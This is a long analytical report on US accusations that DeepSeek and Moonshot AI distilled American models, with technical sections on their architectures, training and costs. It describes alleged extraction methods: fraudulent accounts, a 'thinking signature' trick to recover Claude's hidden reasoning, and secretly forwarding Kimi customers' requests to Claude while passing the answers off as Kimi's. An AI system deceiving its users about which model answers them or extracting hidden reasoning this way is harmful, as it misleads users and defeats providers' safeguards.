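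The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models now come out very soon after the American ones they supposedly copy. A Moonshot AI employee, writing on his own account, made the same point about Kimi K3. Short gaps count against a company having built a whole new model on its rival's latest one, because collecting the replies and training on them takes time. But supervised fine-tuning comes late in training and needs relatively little text. A company could also have used an earlier version of Claude or GPT that had been on sale for months.

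### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Chen and Li (2026) wrote in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that the advisory "provided no evidence". Researchers outside China had made a similar complaint in July about the White House's accusation against Moonshot AI. According to Shen, some called that accusation "political" and "reckless".

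The complaint is fair from the public's position, since the agencies made the accusation and withheld the records behind it. A reader who does not already trust American intelligence has little reason to be certain that the agencies are right. This lowers confidence in the accusation but does not make the opposite claim more likely, and the Chinese ministries published no records either.

Stan points out that the advisory was unusually specific for a public intelligence document. This gave the companies claims they could rebut, for example by showing that they had finished training a model before its alleged teacher came out. Neither ministry mentioned the agencies' dating error about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the ministries were not trying to answer the advisory point by point.

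A company would find it harder to prove that it had never used Claude's outputs. It would have to open its training data to inspection, and few AI developers anywhere would agree to that. An independent auditor could examine the data in confidence, but neither government has proposed this.

### The timing of the advisory

The agencies published their accusation shortly before Bessent planned to meet Chinese officials in September to discuss AI security. President Trump also planned to receive Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that the AI talks "probably" explained the timing, because American officials wanted something to bargain with. According to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026), the accusation could also complicate the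 leaders' meeting.

The advisory's timing has other possible explanations. Caixin Global reports that a White House national security memorandum of 5 June required agencies to work with companies on protecting advanced AI from malicious distillation, and an advisory would be a natural result. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July had also made the subject more urgent. Bloomberg noted that the advisory might speed up efforts in Congress to penalise the companies.

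The White House's April memorandum about distillation also came shortly before a planned summit, that one in Beijing. The timing of both could be deliberate, but with two summits planned within a few months, many dates would have fallen shortly before one. Even if officials chose the September date for its diplomatic effect, that has no bearing on whether the copying began in 2024, as the agencies say.

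### Who gains from the accusation

The Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of "tying the interests of certain companies and capital to national security". It says the United States wants to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and is using its security agencies to interfere in ordinary business. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that American officials were trying to manufacture a justification for further sanctions.

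OpenAI and Anthropic, which Caixin Global describes as strong champions of the investigation, have a commercial interest in it because they compete with the companies they accuse. Associated Press reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have been gaining customers in the United States, where some users see them as cheaper and more efficient. According to Chen and Li, by early September Chinese models had attracted more use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Sanctions on the six companies would probably bring some of those customers back to American models.

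Anthropic's accusations may be true even though it has a commercial interest in making them. Evidence about who sends requests to Claude has to come largely from Anthropic and the cloud companies that also sell access to it. Anthropic's interest matters most where the evidence is open to interpretation. The company would have to invent or badly misread its own records to be wrong about millions of exchanges, but it could easily overestimate how much those exchanges helped a competitor. The same caution applies to the agencies, because they are defending an American lead in AI that they regard as vital.

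In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would rather people did not distil OpenAI's models, but that this was "not in my top ten list of worries", as Gizmodo reports. He may have wanted to appear confident, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation poses a grave threat to American companies.

Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy for training their models on copyrighted work and then objecting when others train on those models' replies. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI told the British Parliament it would be "impossible" to train leading AI models without copyrighted material. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

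This weakens the companies' claim to sympathy, and anyone who thinks that training on other people's text is acceptable needs to explain why training on a model's output is different. The difference could be the contract that customers accept, or the false identities that some of them allegedly used. Hypocrisy does not affect the agencies' security argument, because if a distilled model helps an army or a criminal group, it does so regardless of how Anthropic obtained its books.

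### Divisions among American companies and researchers

Much of the American technology industry has opposed a broad crackdown. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending open-weight models. It was signed by Nvidia and 24 other companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. Washington was then considering a ban on Chinese models. The signatories called distillation an essential and widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without authorisation, according to Caixin Global. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that they also warned that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese AI systems.

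These companies have commercial interests too. James (2026) notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sells access to a closed frontier model. Many sell chips, servers or cloud services and gain when customers can download a good model and run it on hardware they have bought or rented.

In its July statement, the Commerce Ministry cited opposition from American businesses and an appeal by nearly 200 American start-ups to keep access to Chinese open models. But Huang's letter, written more than six weeks before the advisory, did not defend the six companies. Its signatories asked the government to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures. Their position is compatible with the claim that Alibaba used thousands of false accounts.

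OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not originally sign the letter. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI added its name later. It did so five months after accusing DeepSeek, in its memo to Congress, of free-riding. OpenAI has released open-weight models, and it can, without contradicting itself, defend them while objecting to unauthorised copying of its closed models.

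Several of the researchers who commented in July went further than the companies, arguing that distillation was not theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen to lobby the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

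## DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade Chinese shares with machine learning. The fund bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it from its own profits, so in its early years the company had no outside investors and little need to earn money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

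DeepSeek does not publish how many chips it has. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 US export rules, but the US government banned its export to China in October 2023. Press reports put DeepSeek's staff at roughly 200 when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors and includes Liang in a longer list of other contributors.

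### The models

| Model | Released | Parameters, total | Parameters, active per token | Pretraining tokens | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | DeepSeek's own at first, MIT from March 2025 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Built on V3's base model | MIT |
| V4-Flash | 2026 (preview) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | MIT |
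| V4-Pro | 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | MIT |

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most of V3's layers contain 257 small networks called experts. One of them processes every token, and a router picks the 8 of the other 256 that best fit each token. The model can therefore store a great deal while doing about a twentieth of the arithmetic its full size would suggest.

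A router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest idle. Earlier designs prevented this by adding a penalty to the training loss, which somewhat reduced the model's quality. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a small bias that affects only which experts the router selects. The training program lowers the bias when an expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is idle.

DeepSeek is also well known for saving memory in attention, the step in which a model draws on information from earlier tokens. The model stores a set of numbers for each of those tokens, and in a long conversation they fill the chip's memory. With V3's dimensions, an ordinary design would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers plus 64 that encode position, less than 2% as much, and computes the rest when needed.

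DeepSeek's V4 can handle a million tokens at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer. One merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and looks up only the most relevant merged entries, while the other merges many more tokens at a time and reads all the merged entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computing per token and 10% as much stored data as its predecessor, V3.2. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests.

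### How R1-Zero learned to reason

R1-Zero is the model most relevant to the accusation, because DeepSeek trained it to reason without example answers from anyone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) describes the experiment. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, V3 as it stood after pretraining, and skipped supervised fine-tuning.

The training questions had answers that a program could check, such as competition mathematics, coding problems and logic puzzles. A short template told the model to write out its reasoning first and then its answer. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the program rewarded those that reached the right answer and those that kept to the format. Under group relative policy optimisation, the method DeepSeek had published in 2024, an attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ had this advantage over its group:

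$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The training program then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

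where $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ for good attempts and lowering it for bad ones increases the sum. The clip removes the incentive to change any one attempt's probability too far in a single update, and $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a recent reference copy of itself. The formula contains no text from a teacher. The program knows the right answer but has no model solution to imitate.

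The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps. Its replies also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, because the model was more often right when it checked its work.

This does not rule out help from American models, because reinforcement learning can only build on what the base model can already do at least occasionally. When Guo and colleagues tried the method on smaller base models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, it brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. V3-Base's pretraining data therefore matters. They say it consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. They also say they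 did not intentionally add OpenAI outputs in the final phase of pretraining.

V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September, so V3-Base cannot have learned from web pages that quoted it. As a further check, Guo and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had also released before o1. It then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This shows that a model can get much better at reasoning without having seen any of o1's reasoning. But 22.3% is far below 77.9%, and the check doesn't show how much V3-Base gained from the GPT-4 answers in its web data.

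### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style and had a language model rewrite more in that style. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of the rewritten solutions and ran more reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned V3-Base again on 804,745 examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

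Replies from Claude or GPT would have been most useful in the large set of examples. Guo and colleagues say that about 600,000 of these examples were correct solutions from an intermediate version of R1. The rest covered writing, translation, factual questions and some software work, and partly came from V3's fine-tuning set. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens.

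These later stages appear to have added little to R1's ability in mathematics and much more to its skill as an assistant. R1-Zero, which was trained without example answers, scored 77.9% on the AIME mathematics test, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges replies to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6, and on a test of editing code it rose from 12.2 to 53.3. If DeepSeek did use American outputs for the original R1, it probably gained much more from them in conversation and practical coding than in mathematics.

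DeepSeek fine-tuned V3, its ordinary chat model, on about 1.5 million examples. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, an internal version of R1 generated the reasoning examples, and an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, generated the rest, which people then checked. If this is right, the examples all came directly from DeepSeek's own models, but that does not show where V2.5's training answers came from.

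DeepSeek also fine-tuned six small Qwen and Llama models on examples generated by R1 and released them for free. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. By DeepSeek's own measurements, training a smaller model on a few billion tokens from a strong reasoning model can improve it more than long and expensive reinforcement learning.

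### DeepSeek's replies

DeepSeek's most direct reply to the general charge came a year before the advisory, in documents released with the *Nature* paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company's researchers said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output. This is a weaker claim than saying DeepSeek never used such output, and the paper's remark about web pages shows why the researchers could not have said that.

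The *Nature* paper went through peer review, which few AI companies have done for a leading model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed it, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Peer review gives good reason to believe the paper's description of the method, but it is less useful for establishing where the data came from, because a reviewer cannot tell from a description whether a particular answer came from V2.5 or GPT-4o.

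### What DeepSeek allegedly took

NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of running an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for R1 and V3. They name twelve source models:

- from Anthropic, Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1
- from Google, the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- from OpenAI, GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5
- from xAI, Grok 4.

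The agencies' list of skills includes legal work, creative and occupational writing, question answering, coaching, following the rules of an API, and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps by itself. The agencies say in general terms that DeepSeek wanted reasoning abilities, but their list does not include mathematics or competitive programming, the subjects that made R1's reputation. The list fits the part of R1's training that relied on example answers much better than the part that made R1 famous.

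Two obvious teacher models are missing: OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model when DeepSeek was building R1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model when DeepSeek was finishing V3. According to Guo and colleagues, o1 was difficult to access from mainland China, so they took its test scores from OpenAI's reports. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet through their APIs, although Anthropic did not sell access in China. It is therefore undisputed that DeepSeek sent some requests to American models in 2024, but distinguishing training from testing would require knowing the content or volume of those requests.

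Anthropic provided some of that detail in February 2026, when it attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and described three uses for them. Some prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers against a set of criteria, which would let DeepSeek use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A third group asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or Communist Party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects. A benchmark test would need none of these. But even if every exchange had become a training example, the total would have been less than a fifth of R1's 804,745. Anthropic did not say when the exchanges took place, so outsiders cannot tell which model they were meant for.

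In its second count, Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched the February total in a little over four hours. Many of these requests allegedly came from DeepSeek's own customers. DeepSeek's software checked for signs that a request came from a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode and passed some of those requests to Claude Opus. The customers included an employee of a Chinese technology company, who was analysing plans for the company's main AI programme, and an IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's Ministry of Defence. A coding tool can send dozens of requests to finish one task, so 12.1 million exchanges would represent far fewer tasks.

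DeepSeek also allegedly found a way to recover reasoning that Claude normally shows only in summary. Claude's API returns a "thinking signature", a reference that the API can use in later requests to look up the full reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

The July campaign took place a year and a half after R1 came out, so it is evidence about V4's successors. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agentic work, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Claude's replies could have gone into the fine-tuning. The company then combines the experts by training a single student model, which writes its own replies and has its probabilities adjusted towards those of the experts. Claude could not be a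 teacher in this second step, because the step uses the teachers' probabilities across the whole vocabulary, which Claude's customers cannot see.

### Which models the dates allow

Release dates can be used to check the advisory without secret evidence, because a model cannot learn from a teacher model that does not yet exist. The table covers the twelve named teacher models and every main version of V3 and R1. OpenAI never sold a "GPT-4 Nano", so that name must refer to GPT-4.1 nano. "GPT-4 Mini" could be GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini.

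| Date | DeepSeek version | Alleged teacher |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | | GPT-4o |
| July 2024 | | GPT-4o mini |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | |
| April 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, GPT-4.1 mini and nano |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | |
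| 9 July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |

Of the twelve teacher models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time to train the original V3 and R1. Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies describe, which ends in mid-2025. So did Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, unless "mid-2025" includes August.

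The claim is more plausible if "V3" means the whole family up to V3.2. All twelve teachers were on sale by the end of September 2025, early enough for the fine-tuning of V3.2. The agencies' only mistake would then be giving too early an end date. The same explanation does not work for R1, whose last version came out on 28 May 2025, six days after Sonnet 4 and before Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5.

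The agencies also seem to have had the original models in mind. They describe R1 as "released in early 2025", and they attack the training cost that DeepSeek published for the first V3. They can't base their argument about that cost on Claude 3.7 or later models, which came out after V3.

Alternatively, the agencies may have listed every American model that DeepSeek had queried over a longer period and then attached the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models. In that case all the traffic could be real, but the later replies would have gone into V3.2, V4 or experiments that DeepSeek never released. Early access to unreleased American models would not explain the list, because DeepSeek would have needed Sonnet 4.5 months before its launch, which the agencies do not allege.

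The remaining plausible allegation about the original models is that DeepSeek collected replies from GPT-4o and related models in late 2024 and used them to fine-tune V3 or R1. Microsoft researchers reportedly saw people linked to DeepSeek extracting data through OpenAI's API that year. V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, about two and a half hours on the full cluster, so DeepSeek could have added the data shortly before release. The allegation conflicts with DeepSeek's account of its fine-tuning data, and no public evidence shows which is correct.

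### The $5.6 million

The training cost that the agencies call "misleading" comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
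| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The 2.664 million chip-hours reported for training V3 are credible, though some people doubted them. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or $6 \times 37\text{ billion} \times 14.8\text{ trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$ for V3. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* contrasts V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours, eleven times as many. Llama also uses eleven times as many parameters on every token, because all 405 billion are active. The design of V3 therefore explains most of the difference in training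 time, whether or not DeepSeek used copied data.

The figure is misleading only if readers take it for the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek wrote directly below the table that it excludes earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster, which would have been tens of millions of dollars. The 5,000 hours of post-training presumably also exclude the internal R1 model that wrote V3's reasoning examples. The released R1 took 147,000 hours in addition to V3's, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Many comparisons ignored all this. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares V3's $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o.

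The agencies instead object that the figure omits "the true cost of the data" obtained by distillation. They don't estimate that cost, and SecureWorld notes that they offer no independent accounting. List prices allow a rough estimate. At the end of 2024, GPT-4o cost $10 per million tokens of output and Claude Sonnet cost $15. Claude Opus 4.1, which came out too late for the original V3, cost $75 and serves as an upper limit. The table assumes replies as long as the average R1 training example and ignores the prompts, which are short.

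| Assumed purchase | Tokens | At GPT-4o's price | At Claude Sonnet's price | At Claude Opus 4.1's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 replies, Anthropic's first count | 0.8 billion | $8,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 804,745 replies, as many as R1's whole fine-tuning set | 4.3 billion | $43,000 | $65,000 | $323,000 |
| Four times as many, keeping the best quarter | 17.2 billion | $172,000 | $259,000 | $1.3 million |

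Even in the most expensive case, buying the tokens would add less than a quarter to the $5.6 million. At GPT-4o's price, which is the relevant one for the original V3, it would add about 3% at most. The real bill could have been smaller still, because grey-market resellers charge only a fraction of list prices. To spend another $5.6 million at Claude Sonnet's price, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 370 billion tokens, while the agencies cite "billions" for all six companies together.

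The agencies may be using "true cost" to mean what OpenAI and Anthropic spent developing the abilities that DeepSeek allegedly copied. That sum would be far larger, but it would not belong in a table of DeepSeek's chip-hours, just as the cost of writing the web pages in V3's pretraining data does not.

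## Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in 2023 after teaching at Tsinghua University and working on AI projects at Google and Meta. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Its best-known backer is Alibaba, which sells competing models and is also one of the six accused companies. Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot AI in early 2024.

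A funding round at the end of 2025 valued Moonshot AI at $4.3 billion, and within months the company was reportedly negotiating at several times that valuation. Media reports cited in *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim* (Zhang, 2026) said its annual recurring revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $300 million by mid-June 2026. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, said 70% of revenue came from the API.

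### The Kimi models

| Model | Released | Parameters, total | Parameters, active per token | Licence | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | New optimiser, training on simulated tool use |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | Reasoning between tool calls |
| K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | Images and video |
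| K2.6 | April 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | Longer coding and agentic tasks |
| K2.7 Code | 12 June 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | Coding with fewer reasoning tokens |
| K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI's own | New attention design, much larger size |

K2 made Moonshot AI's reputation among engineers, partly because of its optimiser, the rule that turns the training signal into changes to the weights. An existing optimiser called Muon learns more from each token than the usual methods. In very large models, however, it can let attention scores, which determine how strongly one token draws on another, grow until training becomes unstable. Moonshot AI's version, MuonClip, checks the largest score $S_{\max}$ in each attention head after every update. If the score exceeds a limit $\tau$, MuonClip shrinks the two weight matrices that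 produce it:

$$\gamma = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}\right), \qquad W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_k$$

If the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400, $\gamma$ is a quarter. Both matrices shrink by half, so the score, which depends on their product, falls to 100. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on the model, says the company trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

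After pretraining K2, Moonshot AI used a large set of artificial tasks to teach it to use tools, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The company says an older Kimi model and other in-house models wrote the candidate answers for fine-tuning, and language models or people then judged them. It does not name the judging models.

K2 Thinking could reason between tool calls, and Moonshot AI advertised runs of 200 to 300 consecutive calls. Such runs are slow, so the company stored the experts' weights in four bits each and trained the model with that rounding in place, which roughly doubled its speed, according to Pandaily. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that fine-tuning K2.5 on text alone was enough to bring out visual reasoning, and that adding visual examples designed by people made the model generalise worse.

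### K3

K3 uses more than twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its main innovation is an attention design called Kimi Delta Attention. Ordinary attention stores an entry for every earlier token. In three quarters of K3's attention layers, each head instead keeps a single table of 128 × 128 numbers, $S$, and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

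Here $v_t$ is the new information and $k_t$ acts as a label for finding it again. The factors in $\alpha_t$ fade the old contents of the table, the bracket erases what the table held under the same label, and the last term writes the new information in. The number $\beta_t$ sets how strongly to erase and write. The table holds 16,384 numbers whether the text is one page or a million tokens long. An ordinary head of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so it passes that total after 64 tokens.

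A fixed-size table cannot store everything, so every fourth attention layer uses the compressed attention that DeepSeek invented. K3 also lets each layer directly use the output of much earlier layers, and it sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot AI estimates in *Kimi K3* (2026) that these changes, together with better data and training recipes, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing into ability.

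K3's API is expensive, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, six times K2's original output price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with DeepSeek's R1 because Moonshot AI did not sell K3 as a cheaper substitute for American models. Running K3 independently is also expensive, because the weights take up 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips.

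The licence has also become stricter. K2's licence required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. He gives the company credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

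Moonshot AI announced K3 and put it on sale on 16 July 2026. The company acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding in blind tests by the evaluator Arena. Demand was so high that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new members on 19 July.

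Investors compared the launch to the shock that followed DeepSeek's R1. Quartz reports that shares in competing Chinese AI companies fell sharply. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the model was "somewhat distilled", probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and was about six months behind the best closed models. Moonshot AI acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

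Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 23 October, after the period covered here. It is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, and it costs two thirds as much. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights.

### What Moonshot AI allegedly took

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot AI of running a "widespread distillation campaign" since at least mid-2025. They say the company extracted GPT-4o data to train K2 and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train K3. It allegedly wanted help with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics.

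The GPT-4o allegation is possible because OpenAI released that model 14 months before K2. It is also consistent with how K2 works, since both models answer without a long chain of thought. But it conflicts with Moonshot AI's statement that its own models wrote the fine-tuning answers, unless GPT-4o was one of the unnamed judges. The agencies have published no evidence that would show whether the allegation is true.

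In February 2026, Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The requests concerned tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. In a later phase, Moonshot AI allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The vision requests are a little surprising, given the finding that K2.5 did better with text-only fine-tuning, but the responses could have been used in reinforcement learning or in failed experiments.

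In September, Anthropic counted over 23 million more exchanges between May and July 2026. It accuses Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, almost 300,000 such requests allegedly went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, exposed working passwords or keys from several major Chinese companies.

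Moonshot AI allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them, using the same "thinking signature" trick as DeepSeek. Forwarding would have given the company realistic prompts as well as answers. That is valuable, because good prompts are now often the hardest part of a fine-tuning set to obtain, according to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. (Nathan Lambert also writes Interconnects.)

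Forwarded requests probably made up a small part of the 23 million. At the rate of those ten days, they would have totaled about 2.8 million over the three months, or 12%. The rest presumably came from Moonshot AI's own prompts, unless it forwarded far more at other times.

### The list of alleged teachers

The agencies name 18 models as Moonshot AI's sources:

- from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5
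- from OpenAI, GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-oss-20b
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana
- from xAI, Grok Code Fast-1.

GPT-oss-20b, the only open-weight model among them, does not belong on a list of stolen capabilities. Its Apache 2.0 licence does not forbid training a competing model on its outputs, and anyone can run it on their own computer, so Moonshot AI did not need to fake an account or get around a regional block to use it. The company may well have trained on its outputs, since Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

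Some other entries are odd. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and OpenAI withdrew the original versions from its API in January 2024. By mid-2025, a company with a model like K2 had nothing to learn from GPT-3, so the agencies may have meant GPT-3.5. Nano Banana is the nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, so those two entries are the same model, and Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned on. Google's image generator is an odd choice for Moonshot AI to copy because Kimi models can interpret images but can't generate them. Huang told reporters in July that the company had no plans to enter image generation. Moonshot AI could still have used Google's model to make images for training K2.5's vision.

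The list looks like an inventory of every American model available on an internal Moonshot AI system. A company might keep such a system for testing and everyday programming as well as for collecting training data. In July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot AI had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and could "quickly switch between multiple methods of access", according to CyberScoop. If the agencies based their list on the models available on that platform, it would show which models Moonshot AI could access but not which ones it trained on.

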